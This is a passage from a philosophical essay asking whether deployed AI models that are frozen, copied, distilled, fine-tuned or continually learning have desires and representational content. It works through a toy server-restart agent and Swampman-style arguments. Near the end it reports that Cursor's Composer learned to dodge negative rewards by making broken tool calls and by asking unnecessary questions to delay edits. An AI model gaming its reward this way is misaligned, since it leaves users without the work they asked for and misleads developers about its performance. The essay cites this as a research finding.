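Even on Shea's lenient view, a frozen duplicate could end outages for years without gaining any content, because it can't learn and its restarts don't keep it alive. Lalor discusses a different process that might help, in which something moves a creature from planet to planet and leaves it on the first one that suits its abilities. The creature doesn't change, but the good fit explains why it is there. Operators could similarly try the chance duplicate on one job after another and leave it where its restarts ended outages. If that counts as selection, a model can acquire a relevant history after its weights stop changing.

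*Teleosemantics and Swampman* offers a compromise. Its example of missing content comes from Dretske, who imagined a chance-made duplicate of his Toyota and held that the duplicate's fuel gauge would not represent the fuel. But we can still assign Swampman's states "content by fiat", based on what they match and how he would apply them, and use that content to explain what he does. If a state matches two things equally well, there is no further fact about which it represents. On this view, we could treat S in the chance duplicate as being about the server or the page, whichever was more useful.

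Some critics think all these replies fail. Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, argues that dismissing Swampman as fictitious doesn't work, because a similar argument can be made without a fictitious creature. Sebastián (2017), in *Functions and mental representation*, finds the main replies unsatisfactory and prefers a notion of function that doesn't depend on history.

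The philosopher Rosa Cao points out that historical accounts also fit poorly with scientific practice, in which researchers posit representations freely. A researcher who finds a state that tracks truth in a downloaded language model doesn't investigate which rewards the developers used before calling it a representation. A historical theorist can reply that the researcher takes some training history for granted, just as a biologist can identify a heart without tracing its ancestry. This reply explains why researchers seldom ask about history, but it doesn't show that their explanations depend on that history.

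### Copies of the weights

Deployed language models are usually copies. Developers save the trained weights to a file, and other machines load it, sometimes thousands at once. If copying erased a model's history, very few deployed models would have a history.

The historical reading can account for copies because a copy's weight still depends on the original's rewards. The copy has θ = 3.9 because the original did, and the original did because restarts had ended outages. If the developers had reversed the rewards, the original and the copy would both have a low weight, but the chance duplicate would be unchanged. Biological functions pass on in a similar way. A new heart has the function of pumping blood even though it has never pumped any.

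Papineau, following Millikan, describes categories whose members are alike because they were copied from the same original. All copies of *Moby Dick* begin with the same word for this reason, not because each copy separately proved useful. Copying therefore preserves useless features along with useful ones. A copied model's weights all inherit the original's history, but only those that training favoured for their effects would have functions.

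Butlin notes that claims about which artificial systems are agents concern particular implementations, not algorithms. A fresh copy of a trained model could still meet Butlin's condition for an action, even though that implementation has never learned anything. The condition is that a process that includes learning produced the action, and copying could be a later stage of that process.

Copying can give models a history that the original lacked. Suppose operators give 100,000 agents random weights, keep the ones that end outages and copy them. The copies exist because of what the earlier agents did, so teleosemantics can give S a truth condition in the copies, though S had none in the original agents at the start. Lalor discusses a similar case, a second generation of swampmen, and says that people who think Swampman has thoughts would object to even one generation without thoughts.

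### A model trained to imitate

Butlin also considers a model that learns an agent's behaviour without receiving its rewards. Developers can record what a reward-trained agent does in each situation, then use supervised learning to train a second network, a mimic, to do the same. For the agent that saves its users' work before restarting the server, one training example would pair unsaved work with saving, and another would pair saved work with a restart. The mimic could have learned the opposite order just as easily, because its training did not take into account what saving leads to.

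Butlin therefore denies that the mimic is an agent. The examples are as they are because saving first is useful, but the mimic's own learning was not sensitive to that usefulness. Dretske's conditions would not exclude the mimic, just as they did not exclude AlexNet.

A mimic of the simpler restart agent can end up with the same weight as the original. The supervised rule changes θ by α(c − p), where c is now 1 if the original restarted the server and 0 if it didn't. Since the original restarts at 98% of red pages, the average change is α(0.98 − p). This is zero when p = 0.98, which again means θ = 3.9.

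The mimic inherits the original's history by the same test that favoured copies, because reversing the original's rewards would have changed the original's behaviour and therefore the mimic's weight. Copying a file, like training a mimic, isn't sensitive to the usefulness of actions, so Butlin would need another reason to let copies inherit a goal but not mimics. Perhaps a copy reproduces the structure that reward shaped, while a mimic reproduces only the behaviour and may produce it in a different way. This is plausible for large networks, but a network with one weight can produce the behaviour in only one way.

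A better reason comes from the wrong pages, where the original earned −1 whenever it restarted the server. The mimic's training strengthened the restart in those cases, because the original had done it. So the mimic's training favoured restarts at red pages, whether or not the server was down. If that training fixes the content of S, then S means that the page is red, and the mimic's needless restarts are not mistakes. If the mimic inherits the original's goal, S means that the server is down.

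The historical reading so far doesn't decide between these answers. The claim that past reward fixes a model's desires isn't precise enough until we specify which routes from a reward to a weight count. Copying the weight seems to count and pure chance doesn't, but imitation is in between.

### Distilled students

In distillation, developers train a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a usually larger "teacher" model. In January 2025, for example, DeepSeek fine-tuned several smaller language models on responses produced with its reward-trained model R1, without giving them any further reward training. For reasoning problems, it kept only the responses it judged correct.

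That filter makes the student's training more like reward training. A response that the developers keep changes the student's weights by α∇log π(action), which is the same change Williams's rule gives for an action that earns a reward of 1 when the baseline is 0. A response they discard changes nothing, just as a reward of 0 would. Unlike in reward training, though, the teacher produced the actions, not the student.

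Suppose developers distil the restart agent but discard the eight episodes in which it interrupted a working server. Every example that strengthens the student's tendency to restart then comes from a real outage, and the developers would have discarded it if the server had been working. There is therefore a good case that the student's S is about the server, although nobody rewarded the student. If the developers had kept those eight episodes, the student would be in the same position as the mimic.

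It is less clear that the filter would satisfy Butlin, since the student learned from the results of actions it never took. But people also pick up useful habits from others without any feedback of their own. Shea suggests that a habit acquired by imitation may have a function because it succeeded in the wider group, and Papineau accepts that selection of cultural traits can create functions. A teacher's habit that lasted because it worked and then passed to a student seems similar.

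A student may also inherit a goal without inheriting the content of the teacher's internal states. The student often has a different number of weights from the teacher and has usually learned from other text beforehand. When it learns to imitate the teacher, it may use states of its own that developed for a different purpose. This is a smaller problem for historical success semantics than for teleosemantics, because historical success semantics needs a history only for the desire.

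### Functions from present use

Operators might use any of these models to end outages without knowing which one they had. The conference abstract *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* proposes "deployment functions", which come from the job people give a system. These functions would be the same in all of the models. If a model sent a wrong page, S would fail to carry information about the server and so would misrepresent it.

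According to the abstract, Hurshman argued in 2024 that the components of opaque neural networks can't get functions from anyone's intentions. A network's workings emerge in training, so engineers don't have the beliefs about its components that they would need to form such intentions. An engine's designer, by contrast, can intend a particular valve to let air in.

The abstract replies with the example of Roman concrete, whose makers knew nothing about the minerals that made it last. Hurshman could answer that the example only describes what the minerals *cause*. But according to the abstract, the concrete is supposed to last, so minerals that stop contributing to this are malfunctioning, not merely playing a different causal role. The example seems to show that an intention about a whole can set a standard for parts that nobody knows about.

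The abstract's main argument against training history is that it has little to do with the aims of interpretability researchers, who study a model's internal states to explain how well it does its present job. But they also want to predict the model's failures, and training history can be very useful for that. Papineau gives the example of a bicycle that someone now uses as a spinning wheel. If we knew all its causal powers, we would learn nothing more about them from its history. But if we know only that it is somewhat useful for spinning cotton, learning that it began as a bicycle helps explain the quirks that make it inefficient. Similarly, a chatbot may have a state that tracks what users want to hear, because its training rewarded agreement. If the company uses the chatbot to answer factual questions, we can say from deployment functions that this state does its present job badly, but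 from the history we can also learn what job it does well. This makes history useful evidence about a model we only partly understand, but the historical reading needs more than that.

Deployment functions also conflict with premise 2 of the argument from weights. Suppose two operators load the same file on different machines. One uses the agent to end outages, and the other uses it on a spare server to record how often the page turns red. The two agents have the same weights, history and tendencies, but in the first, S has the function of carrying information about the server, and in the second, about the page. If a difference that doesn't affect behaviour can't affect meaning, the operators' intentions are as irrelevant to meaning as past rewards. So we can't reject history on that ground and still accept deployment functions.

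It is also unclear whether content that depends on users is the model's own. A road sign means what people use it to mean, and nobody thinks the sign has beliefs. Shea looks for content that doesn't derive from anyone else's, so he sets aside functions that come from deliberate design, because designers' intentions already have content.

However, users choose only the job, not which internal states will help to do it or what each state must track, and researchers can discover that users were mistaken about both. To that extent, the content depends on facts about the model itself. This may be enough to explain how well a tool works, but success semantics also requires a desire that combines with S to cause a restart. The operators' desire for outages to end isn't part of what makes S lead to a restart, whereas θ is.

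## Changed surroundings, fine-tuning and continual learning

On the historical reading, rewards from training fix what a frozen model's states are about, however long ago the training ended. But what a deployed model's states mean could change if the world changes or if developers train the model again, as they often do.

### A frozen agent in a changed world

Suppose the operators start turning the status page red to announce planned maintenance. The next 100 times the page turns red, 95 are for maintenance while the server is still working, and five are for real outages. The frozen restart agent restarts the server each time, so it interrupts a working server 95 times.

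If a state's content were whatever it now correlates with, S would have come to mean that maintenance is planned. Under historical success semantics, S still means that the server is down and is false at 95 of the 100 red pages. The agent still has the desire that training gave it, and interrupting a working server doesn't satisfy that desire. The historical reading seems right, at least for the first few weeks. In *Functional Analysis and Proper Functions*, Griffiths (1993) lets a biological trait keep a function it can't currently perform for a similar reason, which is that functions would otherwise fluctuate with every temporary change in the environment.

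The answer is less clear if the page keeps its new use for years, because biological functions can be lost. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an emu's vestigial wings, which no longer have the function of flight, although selection favoured the forelimbs of the emu's ancestors for flying. To allow for such cases, Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed in 1994 that functions depend on *recent* selection. Roughly, an effect is a feature's function only if the feature exists now partly because selection in the recent past favoured earlier copies of it for having that effect.

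This proposal has an odd result for frozen models. Only training selected S, so S loses its function once training is no longer recent. S would lose its function even if the page had kept its old meaning and the agent had ended an outage this morning.

Schwartz (1999), in *Proper Function and Recent Selection*, raises the same problem for animals. Selection requires inherited differences that affect survival or reproduction. If all the birds in a species have equally good feathers, or if those with worse feathers die of cold before they try to fly, selection isn't currently favouring feathers for flight, even though feathers are still for flying. Schwartz therefore sets two separate conditions for an effect to be a trait's function. Selection must have favoured the trait for that effect at some time, perhaps long ago, and the effect must recently have made an important contribution to survival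 and reproduction.

The restart agent doesn't reproduce, so its "contribution" would have to be something else, such as helping to bring about the outcome that earned rewards. Under that definition, freezing alone doesn't remove S's function. But if every red page came to announce maintenance, S would stop contributing, and after some unspecified time it would have no function and no truth condition. A needless restart would therefore be a mistake in the first month but not five years later.

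For Griffiths, by contrast, a trait becomes vestigial only after it has been useless for so long that, at the normal mutation rate, we would expect it to have begun to waste away. The weights of a frozen model don't mutate, so no period is long enough and S never becomes vestigial. This seems the better result, because S still causes a restart whenever the page is red, whereas a naked mole rat's eyes no longer let it see. The restart is useless for the same reason as the eight needless restarts in training, so it still seems to be a mistake, even if the agent has been making it for years.

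S could get a new meaning if the operators found a use for the interruptions. Perhaps the restarts clear users off the server before maintenance, and the operators keep the agent running for that reason. Griffiths describes a similar case from Darwin, who proposed that baring the teeth in some primates began as a preparation for attack and later came to express anger. Selection can preserve a trait for a new effect without altering it, and the operators might preserve a frozen agent in the same way. On teleosemantics, S could then mean that maintenance is planned. On historical success semantics, S could mean this only if keeping the agent in use counted as rewarding it.

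### A reward that changes no weight

Now suppose the page has its original meaning again, but the developers fine-tune the agent with a reward that checks only the page. A restart at a red page earns +1, and doing nothing there earns 0. The agent starts with θ = 3.9, so it restarts at 98% of red pages, and the developers set the baseline b at 1. During fine-tuning, the agent happens to restart at all 50 red pages it sees, which has a probability of about 36%. With α = 0.5, each update is 0.5 × (1 − 1) × 0.02 = 0, so fine-tuning leaves θ unchanged.

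If the agent had once done nothing at a red page, the reward would have changed θ by 0.5 × (0 − 1) × (0 − 0.98) = +0.49. Theories of function disagree about cases like this, where the reward could have changed θ but did not. On Godfrey-Smith's definition, the fine-tuning gives S no new function, because no selection took place. Griffiths also counts selection that *would* have taken place if variation had not been unusually rare. We would expect this agent to miss about one red page in 50, so its perfect run seems to qualify, and S could gain the function of tracking the page. But Griffiths added this clause so that a useful trait would not lose its function through a lucky absence of mutations, and it is less clear that luck should give a trait a new function.

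Weights also persist differently from genes. Genes mutate, so selection is needed even to preserve a trait, whereas a stored weight stays the same unless something changes it. If the developers had left the agent switched off instead of fine-tuning it, θ would still be 3.9, and the explanation would still be that restarts had ended outages. On the historical reading, past rewards help fix content because they explain the present weights. These 50 rewards don't help explain θ, so they shouldn't change what S means.

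Rounding can also cancel an update. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) discusses bfloat16, a number format that stores only a few significant digits. Near 3.9, the values it can store are about 0.016 apart. The update of 0.0004 that a success produced in an earlier example would therefore disappear, while the update of −0.0196 for a needless restart would still lower θ by one step. Shenfeld and colleagues found that rounding explained why reward training left many weights unchanged in their experiments. When they used a more precise format, the models performed just as well, but the changes were no longer sparse. Rounding may also explain the sparse changes that Mukherjee and colleagues found.

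### When a new reward takes over

Usually, fine-tuning does change the weights. There are then at least three rules for deciding what S means:

- **Latest reward:** S is about whatever the most recent reward depended on, so it is about the page as soon as fine-tuning changes θ.
- **Accumulated history:** every past reward counts, to the extent that it explains the present weight.
- **Present dispositions:** rewards matter only through what the agent now tends to do.

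The rule based on present dispositions is the least helpful here. The agent restarts at red pages before and after fine-tuning, so under this rule there is no reason to think that the meaning of S has changed. But the rule also didn't determine whether S was about the server or the page before fine-tuning.

We can compare the other two rules by asking how much the original training still matters. The table shows where the page-checking reward would take θ on average, starting from either the server-trained agent (θ = 3.9) or an untrained one (θ = 0). The learning rate is the same as before, and the baseline doesn't affect these averages.

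| Red pages in fine-tuning | Final θ with server training first | Final θ without server training |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.0 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 6.3 | 6.2 |
| 10,000 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

After ten red pages, θ is 4.0, mainly because restarts used to end outages. Without the server training it would be 1.1, and the agent would restart at about three-quarters of red pages. After 10,000 red pages, θ would be 8.5 with or without the server training. The rule of accumulated history therefore implies that S is at first about the server and gradually comes to be about the page. Under the latest-reward rule, a single update of about 0.01 would determine what S is about regardless of all earlier training, which is hard to believe.

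However, accumulated history gives a less definite answer if we ask what explains the agent's *behaviour*. Server training already made the agent restart at 98% of red pages, and 10,000 page-checking rewards raise this only to 99.98%. Either kind of training alone would have been enough, so there may be no fact about whether S is about the server or the page. This would matter less than it seems, since the two readings differ only when a page is wrong.

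Philosophers call similar shifts in human concepts "slow switching". In the standard thought experiment, Oscar unknowingly moves from Earth to Twin Earth, where a liquid with a different chemical composition looks and behaves just like water. According to PhilPapers, the intuition is that Oscar's word "water" still refers to water when he arrives. But philosophers who think content depends on the environment often say it eventually refers to the new liquid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* gives a more ordinary example. British and American English swap the meanings of "chicory" and "endive", so an American living in Britain might talk about the wrong vegetable without noticing.

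Philosophers disagree about what happens to Oscar's old concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Variations on Slow Switching* lists several possibilities. The new concept may replace the old one, or Oscar may have both. His new concept may cover both liquids, or it may be indeterminate which concept he is using.

Jane Heal asked in 1998 when such a switch is complete. In his first few days on Twin Earth, Oscar would explain what he means by "water" with a mixture of old and new examples, such as last week's bath and the glass in front of him. Heal suggests that his concept switches when the samples he remembers from the new planet, rather than those from Earth, set the standard for what counts as water. This fits accumulated history better than the latest-reward rule, because a few days of new samples are not enough to switch the concept. It also suggests why S doesn't change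 its meaning when the world changes around a frozen agent. Oscar keeps collecting samples, but nothing that happens to the frozen agent adds to the history behind θ.

Sanford Goldberg's proposal is closer to the latest-reward rule. He proposes that by default we interpret Oscar according to his current environment, but one exception is when Oscar has only just arrived. The agent that has seen ten red pages in fine-tuning seems to fall under this exception, and the one that has seen 10,000 does not.

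In *Externalism, Memory, and Self-Knowledge*, Kraay (2002) argues that Oscar gains a concept without losing the old one, because otherwise he could no longer remember his earlier thoughts about water. The restart agent can't have both concepts, since S is a single state with a single effect. A language model might, because after fine-tuning the same internal state could guide one kind of action in conversations that resemble the old training and another in conversations that resemble the new training.

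A related dispute about memory applies to models that keep written notes. Peter Ludlow held that the content of a memory depends on the environment in which the person recalls it, while Tyler Burge holds that memory preserves the original content. Suppose a model wrongly notes that a server is down, and fine-tuning then changes its states from being about the server to being about the page, which was red when the model wrote the note. Burge's view seems better for the note, because on Ludlow's view the model would later read it as a true record about the page, and the record would no longer show the mistake about the server.

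### What further training preserves

The case against the latest-reward rule is even stronger when the new reward makes fewer distinctions than the old one. Suppose a network has learned to name handwritten digits, and developers then reward it only for answering with an even digit when the image shows an even digit and an odd digit when it shows an odd one. The network originally answered "4" with a probability of 90%, "8" with 4% and "9" with 6% when shown a certain image of a 4. To earn the reward every time for this image, it only has to stop answering "9".

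Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, training with rewards of 0 or 1 leads to the fully successful behaviour closest to the original. In this example, the answers "4" and "8" keep their original proportions, so their probabilities become 90/94 (about 96%) and 4/94 (about 4%). The new reward is the same for 4s and 8s, but the network still tells them apart because of its earlier training. Under the latest-reward rule, its states for 4 and for 8 would both mean that the digit is even. Accumulated history can explain why they still differ.

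The experiments in *RL's Razor* suggest that reward training keeps a model close to its starting point in practice too. The researchers used reward training and supervised fine-tuning to train a three-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and using software tools, and a robot-control model to pick up a can. They then tested the models on unrelated tasks the models could already do. Both methods reached similar performance on the new tasks. Reward training hardly changed performance on the old tasks, while supervised fine-tuning caused substantial forgetting, especially after training on mathematics.

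What best predicted forgetting was how far a model's behaviour on the new task had moved from its original behaviour. They measured this by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL = Σ π₀(a) log(π₀(a)/π(a))

Here π₀(a) and π(a) are the probabilities of output a before and after fine-tuning. For the restart agent, moving from 98% restarts to 98.2% gives a divergence of about 0.0001, while moving to 2% gives about 3.7. In a small image-recognition network, a curve based on this divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% to 58% for measures of how much the weights had changed. In the language models, the divergence accounted for 71%.

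Reward was not essential to preventing forgetting. When the researchers trained the small network on correct labels chosen to keep its behaviour as close as possible to the original, it forgot even less than it did with reward training. They also found that reward training prevented forgetting because the model learned from its own outputs, not because wrong answers were penalised. Learning from its own outputs keeps the training close to what the model already tends to do.

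These experiments measured abilities rather than content, and an agent whose S was about the server would score almost the same as one whose S was about the page. But if fine-tuning preserves most of a model's earlier behaviour, the earlier training still explains most of what it does, so accumulated history implies that most of its states keep their content. The weak connection between weight changes and forgetting is also a reason to ask what explains the behaviour rather than what explains the exact weight. In the table, for example, θ more than doubled while the agent's behaviour barely changed. Shenfeld and colleagues tested only moderately sized models and leave open whether the pattern holds for the largest ones.

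Forgetting can also be nearly complete. Butlin notes that DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games, lost its ability to play one game when researchers trained it on another. By contrast, Jiang and colleagues found a very local change in their study of the value axis. Training a model to prefer a word such as "grapefruit" raised the activity for that word in ordinary sentences about 25 times as much as for other words. So a model's states could change their content in one area and keep it elsewhere.

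### Learning during use

Some deployed models aren't frozen, so premise 4, that nothing reinforces a frozen model's behaviour, doesn't apply to them. Suppose the restart agent's developers keep the server test running and update θ after every restart. Each restart that ends an outage then makes the next restart more likely, so the agent meets Whyte's reinforcement condition again, and S gets its truth condition from a desire that is still reinforced by reward.

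Such an agent would also respond if red came to mean planned maintenance. If only 5% of red pages reported real outages, θ would at first fall by about 0.009 per red page on average. After roughly 130 red pages, the agent would restart only half the time it saw one. This learning would weaken the connection between S and the restart without making S mean that maintenance is planned. S would gain that meaning only if it started causing something useful before maintenance, such as a warning to users.

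Continual learning was still unusual in 2025, when Shenfeld and colleagues described models as "largely *static* once deployed". Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, is now an exception. It uses people's interactions with its coding agent, Composer, as a training signal and produces a new checkpoint, or saved version of the weights, every five hours. Cursor described this system in March 2026, according to Daily Dose of Data Science. A summary on daily.dev reports that, as a result, users kept Composer's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

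Cursor's Tab model, which suggests code to programmers, learns in a similar way. Cursor reports that releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. A Tab model trained like this made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous model, and users accepted its suggestions at a 28% higher rate.

Continual learning is useful to manufacturers because their products and machines keep changing. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (June 2026) announced a continual-learning feature from MVTec, which makes software for industrial cameras. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) tested continual learning on five years of Bosch maintenance data covering 25 product configurations. The models had to learn about new configurations without forgetting the old ones still in production. Continual-learning methods reduced cost-related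 measures by more than 40% compared with alternatives including ordinary fine-tuning. By late 2026, companies sell products that learn after deployment, but these examples are specialised, and Cursor's models learn in batches rather than after each action.

Learning in batches raises the question of what content a model has between updates. If Composer completes a task at noon and the next checkpoint arrives at four o'clock, its success doesn't make it any more likely to do the same thing before then. If premise 3 required immediate reinforcement, Composer would have no desires for most of the day. That seems too strict, because a person who could learn from the day's successes only while asleep would still have desires while awake.

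We could instead count an outcome as reinforcing if it will affect the next update. But then what the model wants at noon depends on what the developers do at four. If they cancel the update, nothing that happened at noon was reinforcing, so the model had no basic desires at noon. This is much like the earlier problem with Ada and Bruno, where the meaning of S depended on who would train the agent next.

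The historical reading avoids this problem because the content of a model's beliefs between updates depends only on past updates. If the whole training history counts, one more batch will usually change that content little, but under the latest-reward rule it could change every five hours if the developers kept adjusting the reward.

Developers may well need to adjust the reward. The daily.dev summary reports that Composer learned to avoid negative rewards by making broken tool calls, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. Under Whyte's condition, avoiding a penalty would have counted as something the model wanted while this behavior lasted. Continual learning can therefore give a model a present desire, but not necessarily the one its developers intended.

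### Training a successor

Learning from deployment doesn't always change the model that was deployed. Suppose the developers keep one restart agent frozen for a year, record which of its restarts end outages, and then use the successful cases to train a successor. The old agent's successes make the successor more likely to restart the server, but they don't change the old agent. Premise 4 is still true of the old agent, which still fails Whyte's condition.

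Here selection acts on a line of models, much as natural selection acts on a line of animals. Teleosemantics can therefore use the old agent's successes to explain the functions of the successor's states, but not those of the old agent's states, which must come from something earlier. The truth condition of S in the old agent still depends on the rewards in its original training.

Historical success semantics can treat the successor like the distilled student that learned only from successful restarts, which gives us a good reason to think the successor wants outages to end.

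Cursor's system is harder to classify. If each checkpoint starts from the weights of the one before, we can describe the process as a single model that learns every few hours or as a line of frozen models, each trained on its predecessor's results. To apply Whyte's condition, we have to choose between these descriptions, because a single model becomes more likely to repeat its own successes, whereas a frozen model's successes only make its successor more likely to repeat them. The historical reading doesn't require this choice, because the current checkpoint's weights have the same history under both descriptions.
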